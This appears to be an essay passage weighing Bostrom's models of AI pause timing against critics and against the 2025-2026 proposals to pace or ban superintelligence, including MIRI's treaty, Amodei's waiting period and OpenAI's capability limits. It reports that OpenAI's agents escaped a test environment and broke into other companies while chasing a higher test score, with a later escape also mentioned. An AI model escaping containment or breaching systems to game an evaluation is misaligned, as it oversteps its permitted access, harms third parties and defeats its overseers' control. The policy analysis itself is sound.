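If the initial risk is 50 percent, it falls to about 39 percent by the time the system becomes available, to 27 percent after the first 3.6 months of the pause, and to 20 percent a year later. Another year would reduce it by only one percentage point, so the best pause lasts 1.3 years. The best pause would last 3.6 months if the initial risk were 5 percent, and 5.7 years if it were 99 percent.

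Bostrom then lets the planner also hurry the research. With an initial risk of 50 percent, the best plan in this scenario is to skip the five years, get the system at once, and pause for the same 1.3 years. The risk at launch is then about 26 percent instead of 20. But about 12 percent of the people now alive would have died during the five skipped years, which outweighs the extra six points of risk. When the initial risk is 80 percent or higher, hurrying no longer helps in this scenario.

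He sums up the plan as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". The plan depends on the size and timing of the windfall, which are guesses. The model also assumes that researchers who reach general AI immediately will gain as much from it as researchers who have had five more years to develop their methods. If the earlier work teaches them what to test for, rushing through it would make the pause less productive.

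In a further model, nobody knows how dangerous the system is when it first becomes available, but researchers can test it. The system fails each test with a probability equal to its true risk, and the planner can launch early after good results or wait longer after bad ones. Across eight scenarios, the effect of testing on the average pause ranges from shortening it by two years to lengthening it by almost two. Testing raises expected value by at most 3.6 percent, partly because Bostrom assumes infrequent and rather insensitive tests. He adds that tests are useful only if the people in charge are willing to act on them. As with the adaptive speed limit, the pace depends on the evidence rather than on a date fixed in advance.

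### How a pause can go wrong

Bostrom warns that his models treat timing as something that somebody can control. In practice, a badly designed pause could be worse than none. If it comes too early, people may decide it was pointless and refuse to pause later, when pausing would do more good. If it covers only some countries or companies, the work may move to less careful ones or continue in secret. An exception for national security could push AI development into military programmes, where the public would know less about it. If chips and algorithms keep improving during the pause, they could create the kind of overhang that OpenAI warned about in 2023.

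He also worries that a temporary pause could become permanent, so that nobody ever receives the benefits. Enforcing a pause might require a powerful system of control, which a government could later use for other purposes. If people call for a pause, fail to get one, and no catastrophe follows, the public may stop listening to them. But he admits that an unsuccessful campaign might bring in money for safety research or lead the world to prepare more seriously, which would contradict step 4.

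He finds it relatively attractive for the leading developer to use up its lead by pausing alone. Such a pause needs no new regulator and ends on its own when a competitor catches up. A government moratorium could last longer but would carry more of the dangers above. An international ban could close some of the gaps but could also become permanent, because development could not continue anywhere else.

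Relying on the leader is a problem because current leads are, by Bostrom's estimate, only a few months. A lead of three or four months would cover the most productive part of his windfall but not the year after it, and many of his scenarios call for a pause of 1.3 years. Unless one company gets much further ahead, a pause of that length would need an agreement or a law. Anyone who wants to hurry toward general AI because a pause will follow should therefore want the means of pausing to be in place first, and those may take longer to create than the technology.

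### Drexler's reasoning with safety research in place of debate

Drexler and Bostrom each see a reason to start or speed up work on a dangerous technology in order to prepare for it. Drexler wanted serious research on nanotechnology to begin so that public debate would begin too. Bostrom wants general AI to arrive quickly because he thinks the best time for technical safety work comes only once researchers have a capable system.

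Drexler's and Bostrom's plans differ in where the time to prepare comes from. Drexler relied on poor tools to provide it, so nobody would have to stop. Bostrom's extra time comes after the system exists, and people get it only if the system's owners hold back something extremely valuable while competitors catch up. But his plan doesn't rely on other people being irrational, so it avoids the suspicion he expressed in 2014 about second-guessing arguments.

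Christiano's need for larger models gives Bostrom's premise some support. But a finished AI system would not provide treaties or competent regulators in 3.6 months. The model has a single rate of progress for all precautions, so it can't represent a policy that helps researchers while leaving governments less time. Governments would usually be worse off if they gave up five years before general AI for a 1.3-year pause afterwards.

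### Leaving out future generations

The most common criticism of the paper is that it counts only people now alive. Human extinction would also prevent every later generation from existing, and Bostrom's earlier work did much to persuade people that this matters enormously. Häggström, who had worried in 2014 about the effects of his own AI research, was shocked by the change from that earlier work. In *Full speed ahead!*, he calls Bostrom's statement that he is setting future people aside a "deniability clause", because it lets Bostrom argue for speed and then say, if challenged, that he was only exploring one point of view. Häggström holds Bostrom responsible for publishing this half of the analysis first, when the other half may never appear.

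Introducing the paper online, Bostrom said he had planned to cover the other perspective too, but that would have made the text even longer. He told critics there that he does not regard the interests of existing people as the whole of ethics. They might be one part of a more complicated view, and he thinks it useful to examine the parts separately. He asked whether critics would also condemn his earlier papers that concentrated on future generations as one-sided. He also argued that governments come closer to serving their present citizens than to weighing all possible future people equally.

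That is a reasonable defence of the method, but the choice of perspective largely determines the result. For a planner who cares only about whether humanity survives, deaths from old age are no reason to hurry, but other threats to human existence are. If those threats have a 0.1 percent chance of destroying humanity each year, and a successful superintelligence would end them, the planner should wait until the risk from AI has fallen to about 0.9 percent. If that risk starts at 50 percent and falls by 10 percent a year, the wait is about 38 years, compared with 9.4 years in Bostrom's version. Most people's views probably fall between these two, but nobody knows exactly where.

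Counting existing people's years of life also leaves out some of their wishes. Several readers pointed out that many people want their children to have good lives and humanity to continue after them. Bostrom discusses concern for relatives and suggests that it may roughly cancel out, because grandparents who would wait for the sake of the young are balanced by young people who would hurry for the sake of the old. But this covers only living relatives, and there is no opposite wish to cancel the wish for humanity to continue.

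### Consent

Häggström also objects that the paper never mentions consent, an omission he calls a sign of a "shockingly elitist mindset". He accepts that requiring every person on Earth to agree would amount to a ban, but he thinks nobody should take such a momentous step without the informed consent of a solid majority of the world's population. He expects that most people, if asked whether they would accept a substantial chance of dying in 2030 in exchange for a life of a thousand years, would think the question absurd.

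The comparison with surgery strengthens this objection, because a surgeon needs the patient's permission and a failed operation endangers only the patient. Bostrom's own analysis also shows that people's interests conflict. Someone old or seriously ill may have little to lose from an early launch, while a healthy young person could safely wait for decades. He argues that giving extra weight to the worst off would favour an earlier date. This may describe their interests correctly, but it doesn't establish that they would choose the gamble or that they have the right to impose it on others.

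A defender could reply that delay also imposes a risk, because some people who would have accepted the gamble will die while the majority decides. That is a reason to ask people soon and take their answers seriously, but it does not entitle any developer to decide for them.

### What 97 percent would mean

One reader pointed to a footnote in which Bostrom says that the probability of catastrophe can also stand for the fraction of humanity expected to die. In his simplest model, a 97 percent chance that everyone dies is therefore equivalent to killing 97 percent of people for certain so that the rest can live for 1,400 years. Almost everyone would reject the second bargain. The reader argued that the first is even worse for anyone who cares at all about the future, because it would probably leave no survivors to rebuild.

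Bostrom replied that the simple model shows only that life expectancy would rise, not that a 97 percent risk is acceptable. The model ignores fairness and much else, which is why he went on to more complicated ones. He added that deliberately killing people by lottery may be morally different from allowing technology to advance, even if the expected numbers are the same. The lottery would also leave survivors and victims with very unequal lives, which some people think is bad in itself.

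The reader accepted the first point but said the objection also applies to the later models, with smaller numbers. This seems correct. The multi-stage example ends with a 20 percent risk at launch, which is equivalent in expected deaths to killing more than 1.6 billion people. The distinction between causing deaths and allowing them also helps Bostrom less than it first appears, because somebody has to launch the system and would know the odds.

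Other critics asked why superintelligence should be the only way to escape ageing. Bostrom considers what would happen if other medical advances cut death rates before launch. In a scenario where general AI is available now and the initial risk is 50 percent, such advances lengthen the best pause from 1.3 years to 6.3 years, and to almost 15 years if people also discount the future less. He models the progress of safety research in detail but doesn't estimate how likely these medical advances are. When a reader mentioned freezing people for later revival, Bostrom agreed that progress in this or in the medicine of ageing would be a good way to make longer delays worthwhile. But he doubted that progress would be fast, since medicine has so far advanced slowly against ageing and very few people choose to be frozen.

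## The proposals of 2025 and 2026 to slow or ban superintelligence

Bostrom assumes in his models that someone can decide when AI development stops and starts, but at present nobody can. Between November 2025 and November 2026, safety researchers, AI company staff, two chief executives and two members of Congress made proposals that would give someone at least part of that power. The proposals differ on whether research has to stop while society prepares.

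### A treaty that would restrict research as well as training

The strictest proposal came from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in November 2025. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a treaty under which the United States and China would lead a coalition to halt progress toward superintelligence until people can build it safely, which might take decades. The treaty would let everyone keep using existing AI.

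The treaty would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations. Runs of between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would be unrestricted. Anyone with more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or their equivalent, would have to keep them in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. If each does 400 trillion useful operations a second, they would need about five years to reach 10²⁴, so a small hidden cluster could not easily break the main limit, although it could reach the 10²² threshold for approval in 18 days.

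Limits on training would not stay effective for long by themselves, because better algorithms achieve more with the same number of operations. A run of 10²⁶ operations would be a hundred times the proposed limit. If algorithms keep becoming six times as efficient every year, a run within the limit could match what a run of 10²⁶ operations achieves today in about two and a half years. At the threefold yearly rate that *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) cites, it would take a little over four years.

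Scher and colleagues would therefore also forbid research that leads toward superintelligence or makes the treaty harder to verify. The second kind might include work on training one model across many small sites. Inspectors would interview researchers and rely on whistleblowers.

This plan assumes that preparation can continue after research stops. If step 4 of the early-start argument is right, the public might lose interest once nobody is making progress. Safety researchers would also have to work with today's models, whereas Bostrom expects their best results to come during a brief pause after general AI exists. Scher and colleagues expect the hardest problems to appear only in systems so capable that humanity could not recover from a failure. If so, it would be far too dangerous to leave the main safety work until those systems exist.

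They admit that the treaty would give up useful AI, hurt the industry, end the American lead, expose some secrets to inspectors and create some risk of authoritarian control. They also admit that the political will for it does not exist. They drafted it anyway so that leaders who suddenly want a treaty will find one ready, which is close to Drexler's reasoning in 1986. They add that waiting will make a treaty harder to enforce as chips spread. If the United States halted alone, a Chinese company might catch up in about six months.

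### The request for a means of slowing down

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into at least two other companies while trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), Altman said the incident had forced OpenAI to pause its own training. He later said that companies might have to pace development to allow "enough time for society to harden". In 2023 he had argued that general AI would be safer if it came soon.

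A week after the disclosure, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing automated AI development. They were worried about the combination of intense competition and AI that speeds up its own development. Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that senior executives also signed the letter. Willison (2026) counted 1,324 names by 2 August, including Dario Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and its former research director Ilya Sutskever.

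In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, Mowshowitz strongly supports the letter's request and points out that it would not change the present pace. People who disagree about when to slow down could therefore all sign the letter. But it does not specify what should trigger a slowdown, which is what companies are most likely to disagree about. Axios compares their position to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each company gains by not slowing down, whatever its rivals do, although all might prefer that everyone slowed down.

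Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, had dismissed an earlier appeal from Anthropic for a way to slow AI. He told Scientific American that a pause was "literally impossible" and that Elon Musk would never slow down. In September Musk did endorse a slower pace, though an endorsement commits him to little. Amodei says the White House has since set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. The hotline may help in an emergency, but it doesn't let either country check how fast the other is going.

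### Amodei's waiting period

In September, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that he had become convinced over the previous few months that companies must improve their models more slowly, so that "risk prevention has time to keep up". Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest AI companies endorsed a slower pace within nine hours.

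On 30 November, Amodei (2026) outlined a law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which Parekh (2026) summarises in his newsletter *AI: Reset to Zero*. The law would apply only to companies at or near the frontier. They would have to assess a new model's risks before training it or using it internally. Government or licensed testers could block training as well as release. Outside evaluators would work inside the companies, as bank supervisors do in banks, with much the same access as employees. If a model passed a set level of capability without matching gains in safety, the company could not train or deploy it.

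The newest element is a compulsory wait before a much more capable model may help build its successor. Amodei suggests 60 to 90 days, to keep recursive self-improvement, in which each AI builds a better one, from getting out of control. He still calls a general pause "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and because he thinks careful companies can build it safely.

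Anthropic has adopted its own waiting period, but it lasts only 14 days, and staff may still use the new model for safety and security work during that time. The company also postponed the main training of its next model from November until at least January, and moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) attributes the difference between 14 and 60 days partly to investor pressure. Anthropic had sold shares to the public for the first time that month.

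David Sacks, a White House adviser, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that leading companies were asking for rules that would protect them, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026). The restriction to frontier companies partly addresses this, since a small competitor would be exempt until it caught up. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, instead objects that Anthropic's safety standards are far too low, so a company that races ahead to set an example mostly gets others to race.

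The plan is not yet a bill. In a second newsletter, Parekh notes that Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027. That may improve the plan's chances, but President Trump could veto any resulting bill.

### How much a wait would delay

During a wait of w days, the company keeps working with its older model. If the new model would make research k times as fast, the work done during the wait is worth w/k days at the new pace. The wait therefore delays the next model by

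w × (1 − 1/k) days.

| How much faster the new model makes research | 14-day wait | 60-day wait | 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 times | 2 days | 10 days | 15 days |
| 2 times | 7 days | 30 days | 45 days |
| 10 times | 13 days | 54 days | 81 days |

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, found in November that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help as they would have without it. That speedup comes from AI as a whole, and the gain from one model to the next is probably smaller, so a 14-day wait now delays Anthropic by only a few days and adds almost nothing to the time society has to prepare.

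Amodei's rule is best understood as a safeguard against a sudden intelligence explosion, because the wait would matter much more if AI took over the research. If each model could build its successor in a week, there could be 52 generations in a year without a wait. A 14-day wait would reduce this to about 17, and a 90-day wait to fewer than four.

Rivals limit how long one country can impose such waits. According to Parekh, American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of China. If each 90-day wait shortened the lead by 45 days, a six-month lead would last for about four models, unless China adopted a similar rule. Companies might also avoid the wait by improving their models in many small steps, so that no new model counts as much more capable. To prevent that, regulators would need a good measure of capability.

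### OpenAI's evolving limits

OpenAI suggested a measure eight days before Amodei's second essay. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that developers should compare models by how well they predict text. If a model gives the tokens that actually come next in a text the probabilities p₁, p₂, and so on up to pₙ, its perplexity is

exp(−(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n).

A model that gives every correct token a probability of one eighth has a perplexity of 8, as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens. Lower scores are better. Unlike a count of training operations, perplexity reflects improvements in algorithms. A METR researcher quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) prefers it to computing power for this reason, but is unsure that it is the right measure for pacing.

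On 30 November, the day Amodei's essay came out, Altman and Greg Brockman used the idea in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They proposed that companies agree on how far superintelligence may exceed human ability, and loosen the limit as safety methods and human abilities improve. A company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each threshold. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the first threshold should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. Altman and Brockman wrote that they would "rather never build superintelligence" than give up human control of the future.

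This proposal would make research wait for preparation, the reverse of the order in the early-start argument. It would resemble Koh and Sanguanmoo's adaptive speed limit, which also depends on a regulator who can measure the technology and enforce a cap. Constantin notes that OpenAI does not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, calls the proposal a fancy way of saying that there are no limits.

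Language models have for years been better than people at guessing the next word, so a perplexity score also does not measure how far a model exceeds human ability at anything else.

OpenAI wants shared rules because a cautious company otherwise falls behind. It says it paused the training and testing of its most capable models in September, "at a real competitive cost", after another agent escaped. No other company has yet agreed to a particular limit. The Information's *OpenAI’s ‘Pacing 2.0’ Problem* reports that Altman has explained to employees three proposals the industry is discussing, and says OpenAI will probably find it hard to reach agreement.

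### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* in September 2026. The bill would permanently ban superintelligence, regardless of any safeguards. It would also pause advanced AI development until a new federal department had rules and a process for reviewing models. A person who broke the ban could go to prison for up to 20 years, and a company could be dissolved. The United States would seek similar bans abroad through agreements and export controls.

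The definition is much wider than Bostrom's. It covers AI that can "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, AI that people could easily modify to do so, and AI that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The ban would clearly cover general AI and might cover some of today's leading models. Since the new department would supervise the destruction of banned systems, a court could have to decide whether a company must destroy a product that millions of people use.

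Several employees of AI companies support the bill. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) quotes Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, who thinks that superintelligence could go extremely well or extremely badly and that "we shouldn’t be playing such games". Someone who accepts Bostrom's case for the benefits of superintelligence would object that a permanent ban gives up those benefits even if researchers solve the control problem. Scher and colleagues' treaty is meant to end once researchers solve it.

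The bill has little chance of passing in the current Republican Congress, and it will lapse when that Congress ends in January. Its sponsors would then have to reintroduce it.

### How long laws, treaties and safety research have taken

Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares political institutions facing AI to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a full day to say hello. Most of the dates below come from cases discussed earlier.

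| Work | Began | Result | Time taken | Equivalent number of 90-day waits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US rules on recombinant DNA | July 1974 | June 1976 | 1.9 years | 8 |
| EU duties for general-purpose AI | April 2021 | August 2025 | 4.3 years | 18 |
| Human feedback, from the main paper to InstructGPT | 2017 | January 2022 | About 4.5 years | About 18 |
| First post-quantum encryption standards | December 2016 | 2024 | Nearly 8 years | About 31 |
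| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, from Hiroshima to signature | August 1945 | July 1968 | 23 years | 93 |

Governments sometimes move faster after a shock, as when Congress passed the Atomic Energy Act within a year of Hiroshima. But a wait of 90 days, let alone 14, is useful only for carrying out tests and procedures that already exist. MacAskill and Moorhouse mention that the US Food and Drug Administration must give 15 days' notice before its advisory committees meet.

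The companies expect to automate their own research soon. In September, OpenAI wrote in *Research acceleration* that it aimed to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028, about 16 months after Amodei's second essay. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported in May that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, put the chance of an AI fully training its successor by the end of 2028 at more than 60 percent. Both men and both companies have reasons to sound confident, but AI already does much of the work. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* cites Anthropic's figure that AI writes 80 percent of its code, and argues that the company has understated how hard self-improving AI will be to control.

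A process as quick as the one that produced the recombinant DNA rules would finish about seven months too late if OpenAI meets its target, or with two months to spare if Clark's date is right. The other processes in the table would take years too long.

### What cannot wait for better AI

One reply is that society need not finish preparing first, because advanced AI will help with the rest. MacAskill and Moorhouse think this is true of some problems, if people can make such AI do what they want, but they reject relying on it as a general policy. They expect AI that can replace human researchers to produce a century's worth of technological progress in less than ten years.

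They illustrate the difficulty by imagining the last century's progress happening ten times as fast. About 200 days would separate the discovery of fission from the first atomic test, and the Cuban missile crisis would last 31 hours. But people would not think ten times as fast, and courts and parliaments would keep much of their old timetable. It would be as if everyone lived through the century at its actual pace but was awake for only an hour and 40 minutes a day.

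They therefore ask whether each problem will arrive before AI can help, and whether the chance to deal with it will close early. That chance may close because the work takes a long time, because early decisions set precedents, or because people learn too much. For example, countries and companies can agree to share power while none of them knows who will come out ahead, but the eventual leader will have little reason to.

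| Work | When to do it | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Agreements to share power after general AI | Early | The winner would have less reason to agree |
| Spreading data centres and chip production across democratic countries | Early | Construction takes years |
| Speeding up slow institutions and letting officials use advanced AI | Early | Otherwise they can't use AI's help when it comes |
| Rules on the rights of digital minds and on property in space | Start early | First decisions set precedents |
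| Detailed policies for an economy of great abundance | Mostly later | The problem comes late, and AI could help solve it |

The last row is an inference from their tests, while the other rows draw on their own examples. The control problem does not fit the last row, because it has to be solved before there is a controlled superintelligence to leave it to. Weaker models can still help with it, and some of the work needs them.

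So extra time reduces risk most if it comes early enough for the slow work. A wait like Amodei's would mainly help people who test new systems. The institute's treaty would provide years for the slow work, but by stopping AI from improving, it would also delay some of the tools that MacAskill and Moorhouse want for negotiating and making decisions.

### Preparation as predicted, or too late

These events can be read as support for the early-start argument. Companies made a large effort to build general AI, and as it began to succeed, the people closest to it asked to slow down. Amodei says that AI's rapid progress since the summer helped to change his mind, and an escape by OpenAI's own agents rattled Altman. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that the leaders of three rival companies all called for strict limits on the same day. Arguments alone had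 not led to such calls in the two decades since MIRI turned to the dangers of AI. A slower pace now would also give society more time to prepare.

On a less favourable reading, the warning came after most of the time to prepare had gone. DeepMind set out to build general AI in 2010. If serious preparation began with the proposals of 2026, 16 years had passed and, on Clark's forecast, about two remained before AI could build its own successor. If it began with the hearings and summits of 2023, the window was about five years, still much less than half of the time since 2010. The extra time that an early start was supposed to provide went largely unused. Fortune (2026) reported in June that Anthropic thought the time for meaningful deliberation was running short.

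The evidence so far supports the second reading better, because none of the five proposals is in force as a law or treaty, and the only waiting period a company has adopted delays its work by days. But it is uncertain when AI will automate AI research. The independent forecasts cited by Scher and colleagues have medians ranging from 2028 to 2033. If seven years remain, governments could take as long to pass a law as the European Union did and still have more than two years to enforce it.
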